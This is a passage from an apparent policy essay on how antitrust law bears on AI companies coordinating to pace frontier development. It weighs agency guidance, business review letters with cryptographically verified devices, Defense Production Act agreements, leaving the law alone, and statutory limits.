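which is enough to meet the burden of proof. If cartels learn that the device impresses judges and 70 percent of them adopt it, the same calculation gives 43 percent, which is too low. The device stays convincing only if its restrictions cost a cartel something. Independent tests would do that better than a missing price field, which a cartel can replace with a private conversation.

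A US exemption would not bind the European Commission, which can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for an agreement they carry out in the EU. The companies would have to show the Commission that each restriction was indispensable, which would be easier if the device had few terms.

### The case for guidance and review letters

Agencies can write guidance faster than Congress can legislate, and can revise it when the technology changes. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, and Felstead thinks the FTC may want new guidelines. The agencies opened an inquiry on the subject in February 2026. New guidelines could explain which kinds of safety work the agencies consider harmless, and when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

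Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Just Security's article objects that these letters often take months, but in March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about Covid-19 and public health within seven days. The more serious weakness is that neither guidance nor a letter binds customers, state governments or judges. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could have sued even if the department had approved the companies' plans.

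A restricted device is particularly useful here because a review letter covers only the conduct that the companies described. Under an ordinary agreement, the department has to trust the companies to do what they wrote. If they use a device, they can submit its code with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and the department can later check that the approved version is still running. Adding a field or switching to a different data source changes the fingerprint, and the companies then need a new letter.

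### The case for leaving the law alone

Most safety work does not require companies to restrict their products. They can test each other's models, report accidents and write technical standards, and courts would normally judge this under the rule of reason. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told the agencies' inquiry that a collaboration should be judged by whether it is likely to harm consumers, not by whether competitors coordinate in some formal sense.

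An existing law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, might cover an agreed slowdown. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. It is uncertain whether the government would treat pacing AI as a matter of national defence, but this route involves more supervision than the notice in the Senate bill.

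An antitrust case from the 1980s also supports a strict law. Early in that decade, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, faced competition from plastic. A private association was about to approve plastic conduit in an influential electrical code. The steel interests argued that burning plastic could give off toxic fumes, and they recruited 230 new members to attend the association's annual meeting and vote against approval, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability.

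Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. If they are right, the threat of lawsuits is working as intended. But it also deters honest pacts, and current law offers no quick way to tell an honest pact from a ruse.

Under current law, a company could use a commitment device to bind itself alone. It might stake $400 million on a promise to pass an independent test before each release, whatever its rivals did. Because the promise would be unconditional, it would not solve the prisoner's dilemma. But the code would be evidence that the promise did not depend on another company's conduct, and so was not part of an agreement. *Interstate Circuit* suggests that this evidence would be weaker if four companies adopted identical code a week after one of them had publicly invited the others to do so.

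### The case for limits set by government

If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a specified danger level, the companies would not need an agreement among themselves. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. The limit would also cover companies that would never join a voluntary pact. In June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation in advance to any exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public themselves.

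*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues against leaving the job to the industry. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions and that the proposals all benefit the company. Amodei compares outside evaluators working inside AI companies to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it. Karpf also warns that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn may eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that monitoring that depends on the industry's goodwill could fail as Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron did.

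Government limits have their own risks. Officials may know too little to set a good limit, and established companies may lobby for one that newcomers can't afford to meet. Legislation can also be slow, and a limit may be out of date within months. Congress could address the delay by letting an agency adjust the limit within statutory bounds.

Under this approach, fines, rather than a restricted device, would give companies the incentive to obey. The device could still verify compliance, which would reassure each company that its rivals were obeying too. Its records would matter most if the companies agreed to a stricter limit than the law required. Suppose the government capped research at 15 percent of compute and the four companies privately agreed on 5 percent. The law would not require the lower cap, so it would be an ordinary agreement between competitors with no special protection.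 A device that accepted only the government's figure could not enforce the 5 percent cap.
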